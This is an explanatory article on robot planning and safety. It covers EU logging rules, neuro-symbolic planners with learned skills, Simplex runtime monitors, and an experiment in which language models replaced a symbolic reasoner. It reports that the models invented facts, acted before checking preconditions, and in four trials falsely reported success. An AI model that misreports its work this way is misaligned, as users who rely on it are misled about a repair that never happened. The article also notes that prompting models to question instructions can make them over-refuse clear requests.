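EU law requires records of safety-related events but contains much less about explaining ordinary choices. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a machine's control system to log data about interventions and about any safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it must also be able to record data about the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. Both records are meant to let manufacturers show national authorities that the machine complies.

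Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a machine as high-risk if two conditions are both met: the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and the law requires an outside body to assess it. A VLA that chooses parts while a separate scanner and safety controller protect people might therefore fall outside Article 12.

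The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiations in 2026 also covered whether the Act should apply to machinery directly or only through machinery law. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

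Neither law specifies the records needed to answer Daniel, and a robot with a complete log of every emergency stop could still lack most of them. For a symbolic robot, those records would include the version of the knowledge base and the images behind each label. For a VLA, they would include the exact model, the prompt, the camera images, the joint positions and the random noise.

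## Systems that combine symbolic planning with learned skills

Engineers can interpret a robot's log more easily when they know which component could override the others. This matters most in a neuro-symbolic system, because its components can produce conflicting outputs. A planner may select the action of opening a drawer while the learned policy reaches for a cube, or a policy may steer off the pavement while a monitor detects that the robot is leaving its route. Designers settle these conflicts in advance by giving one component priority. That component can be a solver that orders the skills, a program that checks a language model's proposals, a cognitive architecture, or a simple monitor that can take over from a learned policy.

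### A solver that orders learned skills

In Atomic Policy, a symbolic solver determines the final order of the steps, using facts and a goal supplied by a vision-language model. Each PDDL domain that Zhang and colleagues wrote has at most five operators, so the solver can feasibly try every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on until it reaches the goal. It therefore finds the shortest plan for the estimated facts.

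Each stage of the plan has a skill and usually a target, such as "pick" and "the blue cube". A pointing model marks the target in the camera image, and the learned policy for that skill receives the marked point in place of the original instruction. A vision-language model checks new images against a written list for the stage, and the robot replans if the model signals that it should or if the stage exceeds its time limit. On the physical robot, the check ran every 128 control steps, or roughly nine seconds, and the time limit was twice that.

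Zhang and colleagues tested the system in simulation on two tasks, pushing five blocks onto their targets and shutting a cube in a drawer:

| System | Success, pushing blocks | Success, cube in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, whole instruction at once | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| π0.5, one instruction per stage | 26.0% | 16.3% |
| Separate skills guided by points | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| The same skills without replanning | 64.4% | 17.8% |
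| The same skills without points | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is evidence that a planner does not always help. Giving π0.5 one instruction at a time raised its success at pushing blocks from 1% to 26%, but lowered it on the drawer task from 40% to 16.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy had trouble following short instructions across movements that depended on one another when nothing marked the target. They also appear to have fine-tuned this policy on whole-task instructions, in which case the fine-tuning data did not include the short ones. Results varied a lot between rounds of ten episodes, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though success probably did fall.

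The difference between the tasks makes sense because the five pushes hardly depend on one another, and the robot mainly needs to know which block goes where. In the drawer task the order is always the same, so a policy trained on whole demonstrations can learn it without a planner. Dividing that task into stages adds little information, and each handover between stages adds a possible failure.

Tests on a real arm also gave mixed results. In one task, the robot had to read a word from a whiteboard and spell it with letter blocks. When the researchers changed the word or replaced it with a visual clue, a can of Coke on the table, π0.5 completed none of ten trials working end to end and four with the planner. But when the robot had to find an unfamiliar item in one of two drawers and put it in an unfamiliar bowl, π0.5 succeeded eight times alone and five times with the planner.

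The planner changed both the number and the kind of failures. In the spelling task, 36 of 39 failed end-to-end trials involved a wrong letter, order or position, while 25 of the 31 failures with a planner were errors in grasping or placing. The planner also lengthened successful runs of a block-stacking task, from an average of 62 seconds to 129.

Some tasks may not require splitting the work between a symbolic planner and learned skills. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot directly, with no training on the tasks. It succeeded in 98% of the block-pushing episodes, compared with 86.3% for Atomic Policy. On the drawer task, which requires more precise contact, its success rate was 52%, compared with 60% for Atomic Policy.

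Much like the solver, the task graph that Chavan and colleagues propose determines which steps are valid next, while π0.5 handles the movement. In their test of visual cues, the policy chose the correct container in all ten trials when a ring marked the target, and in five of ten without the ring. The instruction mentioned only the "highlighted" container, so without a ring the policy could only guess. A version trained to attend to the correct place and told "left" or "right" also succeeded in all ten trials.

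### Learning the symbols

A person wrote the operators for Atomic Policy, and researchers have tried for years to remove the need to write them by hand. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) describes a method that often planned very well after about 50 demonstrations. Its main lesson was that a useful set of predicates has to make planning efficient as well as predict what actions will do. In Blocksworld, "holding" and the predicates in the goal were enough to describe the data, but adding "clear" and "hand empty" made planning more efficient.

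Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, learn both the symbols and the skills from as few as five demonstrations of a skill. A person demonstrates short skills, names each one, and says which before-and-after pictures show the same situation. Software joins these into a graph, with situations as points and skills as arrows. For a cube and a drawer, the graph might be:

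```
picture 1  --open-->    picture 2      drawer opens, cube outside
picture 2  --put in-->  picture 3      cube goes in
picture 3  --close-->   picture 4      drawer closes, cube inside
(plus the reverse arrows: open, take out, close)
```

The software then uses answer set programming, a method in which engineers state constraints and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them all. Here the operators must produce exactly this graph, and the solver looks for the simplest set of operators that does. Two unnamed facts are enough: p, which is true in pictures 2 and 3, and q, which is true in pictures 3 and 4. "Put in" requires p and makes q true. A person can see that p means "the drawer is open", but the solver doesn't need that interpretation.

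The operators also make the skills easier to train. The policy for putting the cube in the drawer receives only the positions, relative to the gripper, of the objects whose facts the operator changes, so nothing else on the table affects it.

Lorang and colleagues make the demanding assumption that the graph is complete and free of errors. If nobody demonstrated opening the drawer with the cube inside, the solver would have to treat this as impossible, and the robot could never retrieve the cube. Their execution procedure runs the planned skills in order, uses a learned signal to end each step, and does not include replanning. They tested the method in simulation, on tasks including the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and loading a forklift.

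BISON, from Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, learns something different. It starts with the predicates and operators and learns rules for choosing actions, so the robot doesn't have to search for a plan. The method takes each demonstration and works backwards from the goal:

```
needed before = (needed after − facts the action makes true) + its preconditions

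goal:                   cup on shelf
before placing:         holding cup, robot at shelf
before moving there:    holding cup, robot at table
before picking up:      hand empty, cup on table, robot at table
```

It then replaces the cup, table and shelf with variables. The first line of working becomes a rule that the robot should put down the object it is holding if it is standing where that object belongs. When several rules apply, BISON uses the one closest to the goal. A small neural network with fewer than 33,000 parameters turns the chosen action into movement.

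Chen and colleagues trained BISON on 200 demonstrations with three objects in each of eight simulated settings, then tested it with up to ten objects. In some settings, objects jumped to new places at random. BISON succeeded in 79% of episodes on average, ranging from 54% to 99%, and failures often came from the robot's movements. With movement left out, the rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while LAMA struggled with a few hundred.

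The researchers also tested SmolVLA, a small VLA, which completed no tasks. That comparison is not very informative, because SmolVLA had to work from images while BISON received the objects' positions.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, by Pan, Luo and colleagues, describes ENAP, a system that uses no supplied symbols. It groups similar moments in unlabelled demonstrations and learns which groups follow which. It then builds a state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. Each transition gives a rough movement, to which a neural network adds a correction.

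On a real arm, ENAP assembled Lego blocks in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned π0.5, and it also did better at sorting objects and hanging a hanger. The percentages are consistent with only 17 trials per task. The learned machine included a loop back to an earlier stage, so the robot retried when a block didn't fit. But the stages have no names until a person or a language model interprets them, and the machine contains no operators that a planner could use to work out how to reach a new goal.

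### Proposals that a checker can reject

When a language model writes a plan and VAL checks it, the language model can suggest anything but VAL has the final say. PDDL-ART extends this arrangement from plans to the planning model itself. Kamale and Berenson have a vision-language model write the operators, starting facts and goal from one demonstration, and then put its work through a series of checks:

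1. VAL tests whether the files are valid PDDL.
2. A symbolic planner tries to find a plan. The files fail if there is none, or if the plan is empty because the goal already holds at the start.
3. The vision-language model compares the starting facts with the first image, and the plan with the task description.
4. The robot executes the plan in simulation. If that works, the vision-language model checks each action's preconditions and effects in images from both the new run and the demonstration.

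After a failure, the model receives the error and makes the smallest change it can.

An oil change shows why the empty-plan test matters. The oil cap is fastened at the start and has to be fastened at the end. If the goal is only that the cap is fastened, the planner can satisfy it by doing nothing. The model has to add another fact, such as that the cap has been opened once, to represent the work in between. On one oil-change task, GPT-5.5's first draft produced a correct plan in none of ten trials. That rose to three after the first three checks and nine after all four.

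Across six simulated tasks with ten trials each, the share of plans that matched the demonstration rose from 55% for the first draft to 77% after the first three checks and 93.3% after the fourth. When the model wrote the plan directly, the best result was 78.3%. However, in one of the ten trials of a 37-step cooking task, the extra checking made a solvable problem unsolvable.

The checks are not equally reliable. VAL and the planner apply fixed rules, so a file that breaks those rules fails, however plausible it looks. The later checks use a vision-language model to judge work that a vision-language model also produced, and Kamale and Berenson acknowledge that a mistaken judgement could introduce errors into correct files. Their procedure also accepts the final correction without testing it again. Running VAL and the planner once more would take little extra work and would catch some of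 these errors.

None of these methods removes people from the process, but they need different things from them:

| Method | What it works out | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Lorang and colleagues | Predicates, operators and skills | Named skill demonstrations, matching of pictures, and a choice of starting and goal pictures |
| BISON | Rules for choosing actions, and motor control | Predicates, operators, a program that turns observations into facts, and demonstrations with goals |
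| PDDL-ART | Predicates, operators, starting facts and goal | One demonstration, a task description, a list of objects, action names and working skills |
| ENAP | Stages, transitions and motor control | Demonstrations and careful tuning |

Chen and colleagues point out that other methods could produce the predicates and operators that BISON needs. For a workshop with no planning expert, PDDL-ART and the picture-matching method need the most convenient kind of help. But PDDL-ART's operators cover only the demonstrated task, so a new job requires a new demonstration.

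### A language model used only for language

A cautious designer can keep the language model out of planning entirely. In the ship job, HARMONIC used one to help choose between wordings after OntoAgent had selected the content of its message to Daniel. A bad choice could have made a sentence awkward, but the choice had no effect on which part the robot fetched.

This protection is weaker when a language model interprets what people say to the robot. Suppose Daniel says, "Don't bring me one of the old thermostats," and the model drops the "don't" when it translates the request into symbols. The architecture would then plan the wrong errand, and its trace would show sound reasoning throughout. OntoAgent analyses sentences with its own lexicon instead of a language model, but people have to maintain that lexicon. An easier safeguard would be for the robot to read its interpretation back to Daniel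 before it leaves.

### A monitor that can override a learned policy

A different approach, called the Simplex architecture, lets a learned policy control the robot until it is about to do something unsafe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to work by Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. A safety scanner that cuts power to an arm is related, but a Simplex fallback can keep the robot moving, which matters for machines that are unsafe when they stop.

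The monitor should switch while the fallback can still recover. Waiting until the robot reaches the edge of the safe area would be too late, because it might be moving outwards at full speed. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller region, A, containing every state from which the fallback controller will stay safe and return to normal. The switching rule is then:

```
x′ = predicted state if the robot carries out the learned controller's command

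if x′ is in A:    carry out the command
otherwise:        the fallback controller takes over
```

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to a wheeled robot designed to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path. Its state consisted of its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. Both matter because whether a robot 60 centimetres off the path is likely to exceed the limit may depend on whether it is turning back or away.

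The fallback controller steered towards a point further along the path. Before the robot ran, software divided the possible states into small cells and kept those from which it could prove that the fallback would recover. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller. Which cells are safe also depends on how sharply the path bends, so the monitor looked up the safe cells for the bends just ahead. The lookup took 0.03 milliseconds on average, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. Once the robot was safely back near the path, the learned controller resumed.

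In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control cycle ahead was enough to prevent violations. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed its steering for three seconds in each. With the same one-cycle prediction, the real robot drifted 5 to 11 metres off the path. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten cycles ahead, or half a second, prevented most violations, and predicting 15 cycles kept every deviation below 0.69 metres.

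Jäger and colleagues then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver as the main controller and set the prediction time to 12 cycles. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most about a second. The tests with deliberate steering faults are better evidence that the monitor works, because the network was tested in only three runs and never came close to the limit. The fault tests also show that the proof alone did not ensure safety on the hardware. The researchers had to find a safe prediction time by experiment, and they hope to make this tuning unnecessary by including the missing effects in the proof.

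This robot was unusually easy to monitor because its state consisted of two numbers. For a humanoid, *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) uses a trained network to predict whether the robot can still avoid a fall. The monitor switches to a balancing policy when the prediction is unfavorable or very uncertain. Under the hardest pushes in simulation, a confident prediction of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. This could be enough time to protect the robot or someone nearby, but a trained monitor can miss a fall, so it does not prove that the robot is safe.

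*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that run-time monitoring can handle larger systems than advance verification but gives weaker guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using both, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. Combining them seems right for movement, but it is harder to see what the safe region would be for a task like cooking a meal. A delivery robot can also stay centred on its path and still go to the wrong house.

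### Which guarantees survive

A solver's guarantee still holds when the solver is combined with learned components, but only for the facts it is given. In Atomic Policy, those facts come from a vision-language model. If the model labels a closed drawer as open, the solver correctly plans to pick up the cube first, and the robot then can't open the drawer because its hand is full.

The checker is meant to catch such errors, but it is also a learned model, and in the main experiments it was the same one that estimated the facts. If that model cannot distinguish a slightly open drawer from a closed one, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Zhang and colleagues give the checker one reading that doesn't depend on interpreting an image, the width of the gripper's opening, which helps show whether the robot is holding anything. A sensor on the drawer would be a similarly independent check.

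In their comparison of vision-language models, success depended heavily on which model was used. With the same solver and skills, success on the drawer task ranged from 8.6% with Qwen3-VL-235B to 65.0% with GPT-6 Astra, even though every version had the same guarantee of a valid plan. The newest model was not always the best choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash led on pushing blocks but did worse on the drawer task than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

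BISON's developers prove that, with suitable demonstrations, its rules can solve problems of any size whose goals are sufficiently independent. This proof also covers only the symbolic level, and they offer no guarantee for the robot's movements. A Simplex monitor has a comparable weakness because it relies on an estimate of the robot's position. If the wheels slip and the estimate drifts by a metre, as happened to the TurtleBot with its grid map, the monitor may classify the robot as safely on the path when it is in the road.

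The strongest guarantees come from limits that no learned component can affect, such as a cap on speed or Atomic Policy's time limit for each stage. The time limit works even if every model is wrong, because it only counts control steps. But the published procedure does not limit how many times the robot may replan, so if the checker never detects success, the robot could keep repeating a finished step until someone intervenes.

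## Language models in place of a symbolic reasoner: the HARMONIC experiment

In most of these combined designs, a symbolic program orders or checks what a learned component does. In March 2026, Oruganti and colleagues tested HARMONIC with a language model in place of OntoAgent, its symbolic reasoner. The language model chose the steps in the ship job, while the behaviour trees and the task stayed the same. Few other studies compare the two kinds of reasoner on the same robot. The group that built OntoAgent also designed, ran and scored this experiment.

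### How the models controlled the robot

The researchers tested a larger and a cheaper model from each of three companies: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google.

The robot's lower layer sent new perception data twice a second, and each update triggered a call to the model. Each prompt contained the instructions, the whole conversation with Daniel, all earlier commands and their outcomes, a time-stamped list of objects the robot had seen, and the current state of the robot and its gripper. If nothing needed a response, the model returned a fixed signal to show it was waiting. Otherwise it could talk to Daniel, search the engine's service log, or issue a command such as SEARCH, WAYPOINT or PICKUP.

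In one condition, the models had only the knowledge from their training. In the other, they could also call a tool named FETCHPLAN, which returned OntoAgent's scripts rewritten as ordinary prose. According to the text on fetching objects, the robot must know an object's features and location before taking any physical action. Each model had five trials in each condition, for a total of 60.

### Results

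| Measure | OntoAgent | Models without procedures | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking preconditions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the object | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before consulting the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose SEARCH over WAYPOINT | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

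The procedures helped some models more than others. Three of the six models accounted for most of the reduction in acting too early. Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, improved most on every measure, while Gemini 3 Pro did not improve at all. The share of trials in which a model's output expressed uncertainty about its diagnosis rose from 43% to 93%, but the number of invented facts did not fall.

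In 15 trials, 13 of them without the procedures, the model chose WAYPOINT and could not stop the robot in time. It did not recover in any of them. In seven the robot got stuck in a loop, in three it stalled, and in one the model lost track of where it was. In the other four, the model reported success without having found the thermostat. These false reports may be the most worrying failure, because Daniel could go on to rely on a repair that never happened.

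The table also shows that acting too early seldom caused the task to fail. Without the procedures, every model acted too early in every trial, and 14 of the 30 trials still succeeded. Success depended on the choice of command. Models that chose SEARCH completed the task in 14 of 17 trials without the procedures and 25 of 28 with them, a small difference. SEARCH stops automatically at a labelled object, so the robot could probably find the thermostat without Daniel's description. In a storeroom with several kinds of thermostat, acting too early would be a much more serious mistake.

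The paper's discussion misstates a result. When the models had the procedures, they checked preconditions first in only 40% of trials and acted too early in the other 60%, but Oruganti and colleagues warn about a system that checks in 60% of trials. The correct figure makes their warning stronger.

### Is the problem architectural?

A model that has not been given the procedures may set off too early because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Oruganti and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the failure when the model has the procedures, so the fault must be in how the models reason. They conclude that the problems are "architectural rather than knowledge-based" and that better prompts will not solve them.

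The researchers' best evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which retrieved the fetching procedure in 80% of its trials but never followed it. However, GPT-5 Mini never retrieved either procedure, so its remaining errors could still come from missing knowledge. The researchers made the models request the procedures to mirror how OntoAgent retrieves its scripts, but OntoAgent retrieves them automatically, whereas a language model gets a procedure only if it issues a request. Putting the procedures in every prompt would have been a cleaner test.

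The choice between SEARCH and WAYPOINT seems to depend more on knowledge, since OntoAgent follows scripted procedures here. When the models had the same procedures in prose, they chose correctly 93% of the time. In fairness to Oruganti and colleagues, the tool descriptions explained the difference between the commands in both conditions, yet models without the procedures often failed to act on it.

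Some of the measures also favour OntoAgent because the researchers derived them from its own reasoning trace. The clearest case is the diagnosis, where a model scored well if it suggested causes from general knowledge before consulting the service log, as OntoAgent does. But the log is short and points to the right cause, so reading it first is a sensible way to diagnose the engine. The 7% score measures the order in which the models worked, not whether their diagnoses were correct.

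OntoAgent's perfect scores are hard to interpret for related reasons. The paper presents them as reference values and does not give the number of runs. The experiment also used only one scenario, and OntoAgent's developers had written scripts for it. A fairer test would include jobs that neither the scripts nor the procedures fully cover, where OntoAgent could also fail.

The 60 trials are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that succeeds in five out of five trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 45%. Repeated trials of one model at temperature 0 may also be nearly identical, but the significance tests treat them as independent. If three models improved and three did not, and each model counts once, a sign test gives p = 0.25, compared with the p < 0.001 that the paper reports for acting too early.

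Oruganti and colleagues report that all six models ran at temperature 0, which raises a further doubt. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when its extended reasoning is off, and GPT-5 Mini returns an error if a request includes one. Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide, which predates Opus 4.6, also rules out changing the temperature while a Claude model uses extended thinking. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. So GPT-5 Mini probably ran at its default temperature, GPT-5.2 and perhaps the Claude models ran without extended reasoning, and the Gemini models ran at a setting Google advises against. This is a serious weakness in a study of how well language models reason.

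### Other evidence that models fail to ask

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, but several have found that language models often act without information they need. The study closest to robotics, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), tested six vision-language models on 1,250 images from robot datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. For example, some instructions mentioned an object that was not there, and others could refer to several objects. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioned or declined the instruction in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, did so in 16.5%.

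The six models held back far more often when an object was absent (41.3% of cases) than when a request was ambiguous (2.6%). In the ambiguous cases, they usually picked one of the objects. Daniel's request for a thermostat is closer to these. In the GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning effort made the models less likely to hold back, perhaps because it produced more ways to justify a plan. Extended reasoning might therefore not have fixed the main problem in the HARMONIC experiment.

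Two of HARMONIC's models also appear in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which tested models on computer-based office tasks with some information missing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, and GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions. When it did ask, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions. A robot that waited that long could already be halfway to the stores. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5 Mini on household tasks described in text, and in eight of them the model had acted without getting information it needed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models tended to make up missing details for a software tool when they should have asked the user.

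Newer models still have this weakness, at least in office work and planning. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models that operate a computer for different kinds of users, who often left out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

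In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. Between 58% and 98% of the models' first plans were infeasible when some facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when all the facts were supplied. The models could ask for the missing facts, but they were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that affected the best plan than facts that did not.

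These results support Oruganti and colleagues' basic observation that language models do not reliably check what they know before they act, but not the claim that prompts cannot help. Yeke and colleagues added a short policy to the prompt telling the model when to hold back, and tested it on 1,000 of their instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's from 18.2% to 90.8%. Adding examples raised the rates slightly further, to 88.6% and 93.6%.

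This is a much bigger improvement than HARMONIC's procedures produced, possibly because the policy was always in the prompt. But every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a robot that refused every request would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not measure how often the policy made the models question clear instructions, and a robot that often did this would be annoying to work with.

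### A check outside the model

A simpler fix would leave the model alone and put the check in the surrounding software. HARMONIC already passes each model's output through a program that converts it into a standard command. That program could apply a rule like this:

```
if the model orders the robot to fetch an object:
    if Daniel has not described it, or its location is unknown:
        block the command and tell the model to ask him
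    otherwise:
        send the command to the robot
```

With this rule, the robot would never set off without the description, even if the model tried to send it. The description would have to come from Daniel's own messages, since a model could otherwise pass the check by inventing the thermostat's features. A second rule could block WAYPOINT when the robot has to look for something on the way, which would have prevented the wrong choice in all 15 of those trials. Neither rule would stop a model from inventing facts in its diagnosis.

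Oruganti and colleagues anticipate this kind of proposal and reply that such elaborate scaffolding, including forced tool calls and several models checking each other, rebuilds piece by piece what a cognitive architecture provides by design. They ask whether the result would be simpler, more reliable or easier to certify. This is a good question for a ship with hundreds of procedures, because someone would have to write the preconditions for each one, much as OntoAgent's developers do. Oruganti and colleagues also found that writing the prose procedures took about as much effort and expertise as adding knowledge to the ontology.

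But the experiment does not answer the question, because no trial included such a check. For the ship job, two rules could do much of this checking without a large ontology. Making this reply also means conceding that ordinary software can supply the missing guarantee while a language model does the rest of the reasoning.

### Measuring when to ask

A fixed rule works only if someone knows in advance which information the robot will need. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general method, KnowNo, which uses the language model's probabilities to decide when the robot should ask for help.

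Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model first lists up to four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option y a score f(y), its probability of being the right answer. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold:

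```
keep y if   f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

chosen so that   P(the right option is kept) ≥ 1 − ε
```

Here ε is the failure rate the user will accept. To find q̂, the researchers label the right answer in about 400 example situations and set the threshold low enough that the right answer scores above it in slightly more than 1 − ε of them. This technique is called conformal prediction. If the threshold is 0.2 and the scores are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

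For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the lowest score that any correct step receives, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. Ren and colleagues tested this on a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the robot knew. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. To achieve this improvement, it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials.

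The guarantee holds even with a worse language model, because the robot then asks more questions. But it assumes that new situations resemble the 400 examples, that the text describes the objects correctly, that people answer correctly, and that the robot can carry out the step. The last assumption did not always hold in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded.

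KnowNo might not have helped with the thermostat. It makes the robot ask when several actions look plausible, but in the ship job the models apparently strongly favored going to look. If the labelled examples included many such cases, the threshold for counting an action as plausible would fall, and the robot would start asking about clear requests as well. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which OpenAI provides for GPT-5.2 only when extended reasoning is off.

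Later research has also considered which question the robot should ask. For example, *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) looks for questions that are efficient and easy to answer when a person has asked a robot to find something.

### Would fine-tuning help?

Oruganti and colleagues claim that further training would not solve the problem. They reason that explicit instructions are a stronger intervention than training examples, so if instructions fail, examples probably will too. This is doubtful because instructions work only if the model tends to follow them, and training can change that tendency.

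Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this fairly directly in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, on a task much like Daniel's. A simulated robot has to fetch a particular object, such as a green cup, but the user asks only for "the cup". The robot explores a home using its camera and can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. A language model with access to the simulator's data plays the user.

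The researchers trained a small vision-language model with half a billion parameters in two ways. One version copied about 40,000 successful examples. The other learned by reinforcement, with rewards for progress, for completing the task and for asking useful questions. They tested both in homes that the models had not seen, first with familiar kinds of ambiguity and then with new cases that needed more questions:

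| System | Success, familiar ambiguities | Success, new ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Small model trained on examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Small model trained with rewards | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, given worked examples and a perfect description of the home | 96.2% | 94.7% |

Training on examples helped less than training with rewards, partly because the resulting model asked too few questions. So Oruganti and colleagues may be right that examples alone are not enough, but they are wrong about fine-tuning in general. The choice of reward was crucial, since a model rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded, and one rewarded for intermediate steps but not for good questions reached 34.9%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach with software agents, rewarding questions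 that recover missing information.

The last row of the table shows that much of GPT-4o's difficulty came from having to explore and to interpret what it saw. When it was given a complete description and a few worked examples, it resolved the ambiguities well without extra training.

Ramrakhya and colleagues made the task easier in some ways. The robot's movements always worked, and every request was ambiguous, so the results do not show whether the trained model would ask needless questions about a clear request. The model asked about 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. It also failed in about a third of the new cases, so a robot trained this way would still need the software check if it must never set off without a description.

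## Planners and end-to-end policies tested on the same manipulation tasks

The HARMONIC experiment compared two ways of choosing steps in a job where the robot's movements hardly mattered. Most manipulation tasks depend heavily on movement, so it also helps to compare complete systems, each with its own way of seeing, deciding and moving. Two studies from 2026 did this, and in both a symbolic planner outperformed an end-to-end policy. However, the groups that built the planning systems ran the tests, and the learned policies were not the latest. Newer policies have since done better than planners on a shared benchmark.

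### Towers of Hanoi with blocks

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *The Price Is Not Right*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) set this puzzle for a simulated robot arm, using numbered blocks instead of discs and marked areas instead of rods. Solving it takes at least seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four. The puzzle suits a planner unusually well because its rules are few and exact, and the planner's operators cover everything that happens.

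The researchers fine-tuned the learned policy, π0, on 300 scripted episodes. Half were complete three-block games, and half started from other legal arrangements. The policy's only instruction was "Play Towers of Hanoi". They fine-tuned a second copy on short commands such as "Pick the blue block" and gave it an optimal plan one command at a time.

The neuro-symbolic system used Lorang and colleagues' method for learning operators and skills from demonstrations. A planner ordered the moves, and small diffusion policies carried them out. The system was trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking a block, none of which showed a complete game.

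| Measure | π0, whole game | π0, given an optimal plan | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success, three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success, four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

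The paper describes 50 test episodes per task, but some of its percentages, such as 95% and 59.6%, cannot come from exactly 50 attempts. This probably doesn't matter because the differences are large.

Fine-tuning π0 took about 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system, though still only 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car uses in 100 kilometres. That figure excludes Physical Intelligence's original training of π0, which must have used far more. π0 also uses more energy when running, because it needs a graphics processor and the neuro-symbolic system does not. Counting failed attempts, π0 used about 23 kJ for each three-block game it completed, and the neuro-symbolic system about 0.9 kJ. The energy result is more robust than the success rates, because a few small networks will nearly always use less energy than one with billions of parameters, whichever performs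 better.

### How much depends on single moves

If each move succeeds or fails independently, the chance of completing a three-block game is the single-move success rate to the seventh power:

```
π0, whole game:           0.87⁷  ≈ 38%     observed 34%
π0, given a plan:         0.596⁷ ≈  3%     observed  0%
neuro-symbolic system:    0.99⁷  ≈ 93%     observed 95%
```

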